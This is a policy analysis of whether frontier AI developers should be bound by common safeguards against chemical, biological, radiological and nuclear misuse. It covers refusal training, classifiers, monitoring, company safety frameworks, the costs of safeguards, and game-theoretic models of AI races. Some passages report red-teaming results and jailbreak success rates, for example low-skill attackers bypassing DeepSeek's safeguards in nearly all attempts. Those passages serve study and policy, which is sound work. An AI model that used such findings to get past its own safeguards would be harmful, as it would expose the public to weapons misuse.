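# Rules that would hold all frontier AI developers to the same safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

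## What CBRN safeguards are and who decides on them now

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, four types of weapon that governments group together because a single use can kill or injure very many people. CBRN misuse of an AI model means using it to help make, obtain or deploy such a weapon. The concern is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to the public. The same knowledge that lets a model help a vaccine researcher could also let it help an attacker. Developers therefore use safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance of misuse. In the United States, each developer still largely decides for itself which safeguards to use, how strict to make them and when to relax them.

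Biological weapons get most of the attention. A contagious pathogen multiplies as it spreads, so a small release can do harm far from where it began, while a chemical agent does damage roughly in proportion to the amount released. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which states guard closely and a chatbot cannot supply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on a product that browses the web and runs code for its user, ranks biological threats above chemical ones in potential severity and uses biological tests as the indicator for both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares the published policies of twelve developers and finds that help with biological weapons is among the most common threats they plan for. Only six of the twelve name all four CBRN classes.

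The right test of a model is its uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of causing harm beyond what their other resources allow. Testing whether the model knows dangerous facts doesn't measure this, since libraries and search engines hold such facts too. Suppose a hundred people who have never baked try to make croissants from cookbooks and online videos, and ten succeed. Another hundred beginners have the same resources plus a pastry chef on the phone, and forty succeed. The chef's uplift is thirty percentage points. A chef who only read the recipe aloud would add nothing, and even a good chef would add little for a professional baker.

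Uplift therefore depends on who is asking and on the baseline. According to METR, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Those baselines don't change as chatbots improve. A developer that instead used its rivals' current models as the baseline could find that almost any new model provides little uplift.

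### The main safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse all help with weaponisation and to keep its answers general on dual-use topics, meaning legitimate research that could also serve an attack. Training alone does not prevent every unsafe answer, so other safeguards have to catch the rest. OpenAI reported that when testers with biosafety-relevant doctorates wrote prompts designed to extract forbidden material, the model by itself gave a safe answer about 88% of the time.

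Filters are separate programs that read what goes into the model and what comes out. For ChatGPT Agent, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the answer. On a deliberately hard set of examples, this second model caught 84% of what it should have caught, but about a third of what it flagged was biology it should have let through. OpenAI had tuned the system to miss as little as possible and accepted the false alarms. Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are meant to stop people from getting long chains of help with a weapon, above all through "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past the safeguards repeatedly. They are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up.

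Account monitoring works over a longer span. OpenAI's analysis of how an attack might unfold suggests that an attacker would have to use the model repeatedly over weeks or months, which gives automated systems and human reviewers time to notice. The company bans such users and may inform the police in extreme cases. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026).

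These safeguards hinder legitimate biologists, so developers also offer vetted access. Under OpenAI's design, an approved customer in a field such as biodefence gets detailed answers to dual-use questions, but weaponisation requests are still blocked.

The last safeguard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies them can run the model with no filter and no monitoring. Anthropic described more than a hundred security controls when it first strengthened its protections, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are very large files, this limit makes them slow to steal and a thief easier to catch.

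### How a company safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's written policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023. Most move from a threat scenario to a capability threshold, then to an evaluation and finally to a required safeguard. OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT Agent shows each step.

OpenAI first worked with outside biosecurity experts to identify who might attempt a biological attack, which steps an attacker could not skip, and where a model could help. The most important scenario was a novice trying to create a known threat. OpenAI based its High threshold on this scenario. A model reaches it if it can give meaningful help to someone with only a basic relevant technical background. A further threshold, Critical, includes models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

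The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can give dangerous help. OpenAI ran much of it on a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The results were mixed. On 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model tested beat the average human score of 40%, even the much older GPT-4o. On 108 open-ended questions about laboratory protocols with errors planted in them, every model scored below 42%, the median for a group of 19 scientists with doctorates. Seven specialists who spent several hours each with the helpful-only version thought it could greatly speed up people with laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes in its answers that could delay a semi-experienced user by months. None of this measures whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon. Nobody could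 responsibly run that experiment, so someone has to make a judgment.

OpenAI commits not to release a model at its High capability level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether the remaining, or residual, risk is small enough. An outside research group, FAR.AI, spent 40 hours attacking the safeguards and found three partial weaknesses, though it also thought the product more resistant than comparable models. But OpenAI chose the scenario, set the threshold, commissioned the tests, interpreted the results and approved its own safeguards.

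### The first activations, in 2025

Anthropic was the first of the two to switch on its stronger protections, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* grades protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). All earlier Claude models had run under ASL-2, which included trained refusals and defences against opportunistic theft of the weights. ASL-3 is meant to hold against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. The version of the policy then in force allowed Anthropic to release a model that was sufficiently far below the capability thresholds, or one that had passed them and carried the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below. It had not settled whether Opus 4 was, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution and reserved the right to loosen the protections if later tests were reassuring.

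Days earlier, on 14 May, Anthropic had edited the standard it was about to meet. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders"; the new text also excluded sophisticated insiders in general and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic (2026) lists this as a minor revision in its public change log. The change may have been minor, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree to it.

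OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, the first product it classified as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). It too said that it lacked definitive evidence. Its earlier models had already been close to High, and it reasoned that a series of small gains could push a model past the threshold even if no single gain looked important. Before release, 16 testers with relevant doctorates submitted 179 attempts and queries, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The company either fixed each of these or judged the content permissible on review. It soon gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating.

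So both companies acted before they had proof, which is to their credit, but it also means that the decision to act was a judgement call. A less cautious developer with the same test results could have called its model safe without breaking any promise.

The newest models run under later versions of these arrangements. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026, it described a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as available to all users with strong biology safeguards,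 and Mythos as available to organisations that pass a verification programme.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 does not reach the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's review of the company's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have met the threshold. The evidence he quotes is mixed. In an exercise with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report from such exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic had already written that the judgment was "much less clear" for the earlier Mythos 5 than before, and that without safeguards that model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

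Developers loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on the model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 under the same framework it had used for ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level.

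### Who can oblige a developer to keep its safeguards

When ChatGPT Agent came out, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted a remark from the publication Transformer that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". That was a fair description then but is now partly out of date. How much has changed depends on where a developer's duty to apply safeguards comes from.

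A company's own policy is the weakest source of safeguards because the company can rewrite it, including any pledge that sounds firm. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" and published eight versions of it between September 2023 and May 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, explains one such pledge in the current generation: Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protections on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

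At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies publicly promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR could find only twelve published frameworks. Breaking the promise could embarrass a company but carries no fine.

A contract is enforceable only between its parties and only on the terms it contains. A government department buying access to a model could require particular safeguards, but a rival developer with no such customer would have no contractual duty to provide them. The contracts that ordinary users accept put obligations on the user instead. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, bind users not to misuse the product.

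Two laws now matter most for a US frontier developer's duties on CBRN. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish a framework that covers CBRN risk, and the state can fine them for not following it, with penalties of up to one million dollars per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). New York's RAISE Act, which is broadly similar, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act applies to developers whose models are on the European market, and its Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed, commits them to assess and manage CBRN risk. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on the five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists, Gounder (2026) therefore goes a little too far in saying that "there are no legal guardrails" against such use. She is right that Anthropic acted voluntarily, in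 that SB 53 lets developers decide how much monitoring to promise.

Two developers can therefore both comply with SB 53 and still owe the public different levels of protection, because a developer that promises less is required to do less.

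## What safeguards cost and how unevenly developers apply them

The case for putting every developer under the same duty rests on the claims that safeguards burden careful developers in ways that careless rivals avoid, and that some rivals do less. There is strong evidence that developers differ, but weaker evidence that the burden is serious, at least for the safeguards in use today.

### What the safeguards cost

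Computing is the easiest cost to measure, because a filter is a model that runs alongside the one it protects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that Anthropic's filters added 23.7% to the computing Claude needed to answer users. A rival without filters could have charged less or kept the savings as profit.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut the compute overhead to 3.5% of what the previous generation of filters required. They did this by first screening traffic with a "linear probe", a detector that needs very little compute and uses numbers Claude already computes as it writes. The probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1%. The headline figure in *Constitutional Classifiers++*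 is a fortyfold saving, but that is relative to an experimental version that used 50% more compute than the previous generation. Relative to the previous generation, the saving is about 29-fold.

The newer, cheaper filters don't seem to be weaker than the older ones. Outside testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older filters in 695,000 attempts, and one in the newer filters in 198,000. At the older filters' rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so the apparent improvement rests on small numbers.

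Filters also refuse harmless requests. The 2025 filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* page describes as not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, but Cunningham and colleagues put the previous generation's rate at 0.073% in their own comparison, which would make the drop about a third.

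Those averages are a poor guide to the burden on biologists, because most people never ask Claude about biology. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs, tested three Claude models on biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 83% of the toxins, Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6% and 76%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with none of either. Since Sonnet and Opus refused similar shares of the toxins, most of Sonnet's extra false alarms added little or no protection. Much of the burden on biologists may therefore come from failing to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones, which a developer can fix without giving up protection. Anthropic seems to have thought so too, since it loosened its biology safeguards in August 2026. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged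 harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so the component that makes filtering more efficient may also make it more annoying for scientists.

The effect of delay is harder to estimate. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, allowed about a month to fully test a notably more capable model and decide how to treat it. One way to judge how much a month matters is to compare it with the lead US companies have over Chinese ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and had roughly the overall capabilities of an OpenAI model from December 2025 (CAISI, 2026). If the lead is about six months, a month's delay uses up a sixth of it. In practice the loss is smaller,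 because developers can test a model while they prepare its launch in other ways.

Waiting for convincing evidence would take much longer. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of biological risk and found that more powerful models come out before such studies finish. That helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both switched on safeguards as a precaution in 2025. Acting as a precaution lets a developer sell its product, which a rule requiring proof first might prevent. The stakes also rise with capability. After rating GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards during development as well as before release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

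Staff and testing are mostly fixed costs, so they burden a small developer more than a large one. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of employees. For the 2025 filters, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to break them, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and logged more than 3,000 hours of attempts. Testing the 2026 system took about 1,700 more hours. Some of this spending would happen without CBRN safeguards, because a company whose main asset is its model weights would spend heavily on guarding them anyway.

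Finally, a developer that wants to keep its safeguards in place cannot publish the weights of its most capable models, because users can train the safeguards out of a downloaded copy. Anthropic conceded in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that a model with published weights might never pass its ASL-3 tests. Such a developer gives up real business. CAISI notes that Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. But a company that charges for access already has a commercial reason to keep its weights private, so only some of the lost sales are a cost of the safeguards.

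Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". This deserves some weight because Anthropic was explaining why it was withdrawing other commitments, so it had good reason to stress the burden of safety measures. It added that the next levels might be different, citing the top security standard defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop the most capable states and which RAND considers "currently not possible".

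### How far developers differ

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a company survey up to 3 June 2026, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded each domain using their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall results and the two domains closest to CBRN safeguards. An A counts as 4.0 and an F as 0.

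| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute failed one company from each of the United States, China and Europe, so the gap is not simply between American and Chinese developers. The European company, Mistral, came last. The institute told four of the nine companies it graded to publish a full safety framework. xAI has one, but the reviewers complained that it does not tie a breached threshold to any decision about release. These grades are expert opinions about safety in general, so a company can gain marks for protecting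 whistleblowers and still have a poor biology filter.

Company frameworks also differ in what they cover and when they apply. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve policies, Meta's covers chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones, and Cohere's covers no CBRN weapons at all. Only seven of the twelve companies commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities when they test it, and a weaker test can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a research topic with no High or Critical threshold, on the grounds that the necessary expertise is classified and the physical barriers are high. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with these weapons.

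System cards don't show which company does more to prevent misuse, because each company designs its own tests. For example, readers can't compare OpenAI's score on virology questions with the results of Anthropic's bacteriophage exercise to determine which model is safer.

Outside tests give firmer figures, mostly for Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. When testers used jailbreaks, DeepSeek's model answered 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Those requests were not specifically about CBRN. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about CBRN, cyberattacks and terrorism. Attackers with little skill got past its built-in safeguards in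 98–100% of attempts in every area.

Other Chinese models did somewhat better or faced narrower tests. CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed" because the model helped develop cyber exploits but blocked some other requests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyber risks, where the model offered no resistance, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported. A commentary from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes Chinese safeguards as "consistently weak", which is slightly stronger than the GLM-5.2 result supports. Its author also wants the United States to weaken China's AI developers, which readers should bear in mind.

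Even so, the difference between 8% and 94% is too large to be explained by CAISI's choice of questions. No single CBRN test has been applied to every major developer, including the American ones. Without one, the claim that some rivals do much less is well established for DeepSeek and plausible for xAI and Mistral, and the ranking among the top three is mostly a matter of judgement.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

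Some companies account for competitors' behaviour in their own policies. The clearest example is the "marginal risk" section of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

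These conditions limit how far OpenAI could relax its safeguards, but another passage in the framework has no such limits. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A careless competitor could therefore influence OpenAI's decision without OpenAI invoking the marginal-risk section or telling the public.

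The section still appears to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it meets new laws, and wrote there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. It applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra in September.

Meta's policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, sets thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, this means that a model counts as less dangerous once someone else has released an equally dangerous one. Meta has since updated its framework, and the Future of Life Institute lists the company with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of the four cited competitors as a reason.

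Anthropic put a similar provision in footnote 17 of version 2.1 of its policy. It said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

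### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

That footnote no longer exists because Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. GovAI explains that under the earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy instead separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and to issue a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

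Anthropic gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could neither show that a model was safe nor persuade anyone else that it was dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the protections it had planned for more capable models would also be very hard for a company to achieve alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

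In the current version of its policy, version 3.4 from July 2026, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is the argument for common rules. But Anthropic also writes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because of a disadvantage it expected, so the change is not evidence that safeguards have already caused it to lose its position.

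For CBRN, the practical effect depends on the threshold. Little has changed at CB-1, the lower one, because Anthropic has pledged to keep at least ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. At CB-2, the threshold for help with new weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to resist even well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security close to the second-highest of RAND's five levels. But it commits itself only to extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. The difference is a reasonable indication of what the company thinks it cannot do alone. It has not mattered yet because Anthropic judges that even Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2.

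Version 3.4 also contains promises that work in the opposite direction from footnote 17. If all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, Anthropic will match them, and it will delay its own models until it does. It will also delay them if it has a clear lead. But both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines mainly by their ability to automate AI research. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not trigger them. Under a weaker promise that covers all the main risks, Anthropic will make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

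Supporters and critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if others did less. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but any company has that freedom, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote of a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

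Two members of the Future of Life Institute's panel judged the industry as a whole more harshly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said companies had backed away from promises to match their safety measures to what their systems can do, and now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", though he welcomed recent gestures by chief executives towards a coordinated pause or slowdown. Neither remark was specifically about Anthropic or CBRN safeguards, and Anthropic kept its CBRN safeguards.

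### Whether careful developers lose business

Falling costs weaken the claim that filters put a developer at a disadvantage. A developer whose filters add 1% to its computing costs has a much weaker case than one whose filters add 24%, and a rival that still runs no effective filter probably has some reason other than computing costs.

Efficient engineering can evidently matter more to a model's price than its safeguards do. In CAISI's 2025 comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). That difference is larger than the entire overhead of Anthropic's first filters.

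Safeguards might attract customers. Companies that buy AI worry about their suppliers, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treated the institute's grades as a question of "vendor governance". Anthropic, which has the best grade, has agreed to make Claude available to all of the accounting firm KPMG's more than 276,000 employees. Neither fact shows that CBRN safeguards won a sale, since KPMG may have chosen Claude because it liked the product.

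Business customers are also likely to care more about safeguards that protect them than about safeguards against CBRN misuse. CAISI found DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that resists such instructions, because the bank would suffer the loss if the model followed them. It has little reason to pay extra for a model that also refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, since that benefit goes to the public at large.

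## How a common rule would remove the competitive disadvantage

If customers won't pay for CBRN safeguards, a law could at least make every developer bear the cost. The argument for such a common rule rests on five premises:

1. Safeguards against CBRN misuse cost a developer something.
2. A rival without them gains at the careful developer's expense.
3. A binding rule would put the cost on both.
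4. The government would enforce the rule.
5. No important developer would be outside it.

If all five are true, no developer can win business by protecting the public less. There are reasons to doubt each one, and a hypothetical example helps show how much this conclusion depends on it.

### A worked example

Firms A and B sell similar AI models and would each earn 100 before the effects below. Safeguards cost a firm 3. If only one firm has them, the other takes 8 in earnings from it, because some users prefer a model that refuses less or comes out sooner. Each firm without safeguards also costs A and B 5 each in expected harm, for example through a public backlash after an attack. The table shows what Firm A earns in each case.

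| | B has safeguards | B has none |
|---|---|---|
| A has safeguards | 97 | 84 |
| A has none | 103 | 90 |

Whatever B does, A earns 6 more by skipping safeguards, because it saves 3 and wins or keeps 8 in business but suffers an extra 5 in harm. B faces the same choice, so both skip safeguards and each earns 90, although each would have earned 97 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

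A rule solves the problem if the average penalty for breaking it is more than 6. The average penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the firm, so if that chance is 25%, the fine must exceed 24. Both firms then keep their safeguards and earn 97.

These figures include only the firms' losses, but a pandemic would mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with either firm. If safeguards cost 12 instead of 3, both firms would rather skip them and earn 90 than keep them and earn 88, but a rule requiring them could still be worth having for everyone else.

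### Costs and lost business

Filters now need little computing, but computing is only part of the cost of safeguards. The dilemma would remain even if the full cost fell from 3 to zero, because Firm A would take 8 from its rival by skipping safeguards and suffer only 5 in extra harm, for a net gain of 3.

Most of the argument therefore depends on the 8, which has the least evidence behind it. If a firm without safeguards could take less than 2 from its rival, it would have nothing to gain by skipping them. It is plausible that the firm could take so little, since few customers want the answers that CBRN safeguards block.

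A defender of common rules can reply that developers act on losses they fear as well as those they have suffered, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a private risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not to risk preferences alone.

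However, the researchers designed the game so that unsafe development gave players an advantage, so their experiment cannot show whether it gives real developers one. If developers merely overestimate the sales they would lose by adopting safeguards, good sales data would be a less burdensome remedy than a law.

### What formal models of AI races add

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and that this is a collective action problem. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, lose little if a rival defects, and gain little by defecting themselves. In the example of Firms A and B, A loses 13 if it keeps its safeguards and B drops them, and gains 6 if it drops its own. A penalty reduces the gain from defecting, which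 makes it safer to trust the other firm. But Askell and her colleagues also looked for ways companies could build trust without waiting for a law, such as joint research and more openness to oversight.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) focus on speed. In their model, developers work through a series of steps, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which is shared if there is a tie. A safe developer pays a cost and works at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and works at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Simulated developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

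When the prize is large and near, income earned along the way hardly matters. If all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. As a group, they therefore do better if all are safe when *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

The risk of disaster must be much higher before individual developers choose safety. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer gets the whole prize and a safe one gets half. Against an unsafe rival, an unsafe developer gets half and a safe one gets nothing. Over the two cases combined, the unsafe developer gets three times as much, before allowing for speed and disasters. Safe strategies therefore spread only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *p* is the probability of disaster and *s* is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development.

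Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. If the risk of disaster is above 78%, developers choose safety without a rule. Between 33% and 78%, they choose unsafe development even though all of them would do better with safety, so regulation helps. Below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that forcing developers to be safe would reduce welfare.

That last conclusion does not apply to CBRN misuse, because the model measures welfare by what the developers earn. An extension spreads the damage from a disaster among the competitors, but a pandemic would also harm many other people. A 10% chance of one would be intolerable however much the developers gained. The model's single prize also poorly describes a market in which several companies sell similar AI systems.

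The model gives a good reason to limit CBRN rules to AI models with dangerous capabilities, since a rule can do more harm than good where the risk is low. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) similarly argues that a regulator that punishes every unsafe choice, regardless of conditions, can suppress useful innovation.

Governments could also reward firms for using safeguards. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) studies both rewards and penalties. In the two-firm example, paying each firm slightly more than 6 for verified safeguards would work as well as an expected penalty of that size. But the government would have to pay more than 12 every time both firms used the safeguards, whereas no firm would ever pay a fine that deterred everyone.

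### What a rule can make equal

Lawmakers can require every developer to follow the same procedure, which means writing a safety framework, testing its models and following its own policy. They can instead require the same safeguard for a given capability, the same residual risk, or the same burden relative to a company's size. These goals conflict when companies differ.

Suppose a large developer with $1 billion in revenue and a small one with $20 million release equally capable models. An effective filter costs each of them $3 million a year and misses one dangerous request in a hundred. The large developer receives 10,000 dangerous requests a year and the small one 100.

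| What is equal | Large developer | Small developer | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Promises a filter and runs it | Promises no filter and runs none | The protection |
| Safeguard | Spends 0.3% of revenue; 100 dangerous requests get through | Spends 15% of revenue; one gets through | The burden and the residual risk |
| Residual risk, at 100 requests a year | Needs the filter | Needs no filter | The protection and the burden |
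| Burden, at 0.3% of revenue | Spends $3 million and has a filter | Spends $60,000 and cannot afford one | The protection |

Residual risk would not stay equal in this example. Attackers would learn that the small developer's model has no filter and move to it, so its 100 dangerous requests could soon become thousands. To make equal residual risk the goal, regulators would also need a reliable way to estimate it, and developers' published test results do not provide one.

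Requiring the same safeguard for the same capability does the most to remove the disadvantage in the two-firm example, because neither firm can win customers by dropping its filter. The cost would still be unequal, since the small developer pays 15% of its revenue. Lawmakers could reduce that burden without reducing protection, for instance by paying for tools that any developer could use. Requiring only equal procedure does the least, because a developer that promises little, as SB 53 allows, can still undercut one that promises more.

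### Enforcement

CBRN safeguards are hard to police because most of the time nobody is attempting an attack, and a model without a filter then looks like any other. If the regulator caught only one violation in twenty, the fine in the two-firm example would have to exceed 120 to deter violations, which is more than a firm earns.

Real fines can be far too small to deter violations. With a 25% chance of detection, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation deters a company only from violations worth less than $250,000 to it, although bad publicity and repeated violations would add to the deterrent. In some of Han and colleagues' simulations, an unsafe developer had a 50% chance of detection in each round and lost that round's earnings if caught. Unsafe development still won at moderate levels of risk, because the final prize was 2,500 times the benefit available in a round.

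A regulator can make up for small fines by catching more violations. If inspectors could test a developer's filters directly and caught three out of four violations, a fine just above 8 would be enough in the two-firm example. The government can also threaten to take away something worth more than the fine, such as public funding or permission to sell.

### Developers outside the rule

Suppose a third firm, C, enters the market and the rule does not apply to it. C has no safeguards, takes 8 from each firm that has them, and causes every firm 5 in expected harm. A and B obey the rule and earn 84 each, while C earns 111. Without any rule, all three would skip safeguards and earn 85 each.

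A and B are therefore slightly worse off than they would be with no rule, even though the expected harm to each has fallen from 15 to 5. The public gains a great deal from this incomplete rule, but the companies that obey it have a reason to lobby against it. A third competitor also raises the gain from skipping safeguards from 6 to 14, because a firm that cheats can take business from two rivals. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 56 to deter cheating.

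C's effect on A and B depends on how many customers it can attract. If C could take less than 7 from each of them, they would be better off with the rule than without it. An obscure model that few people buy does not put careful developers at a disadvantage, though it could still help an attacker.

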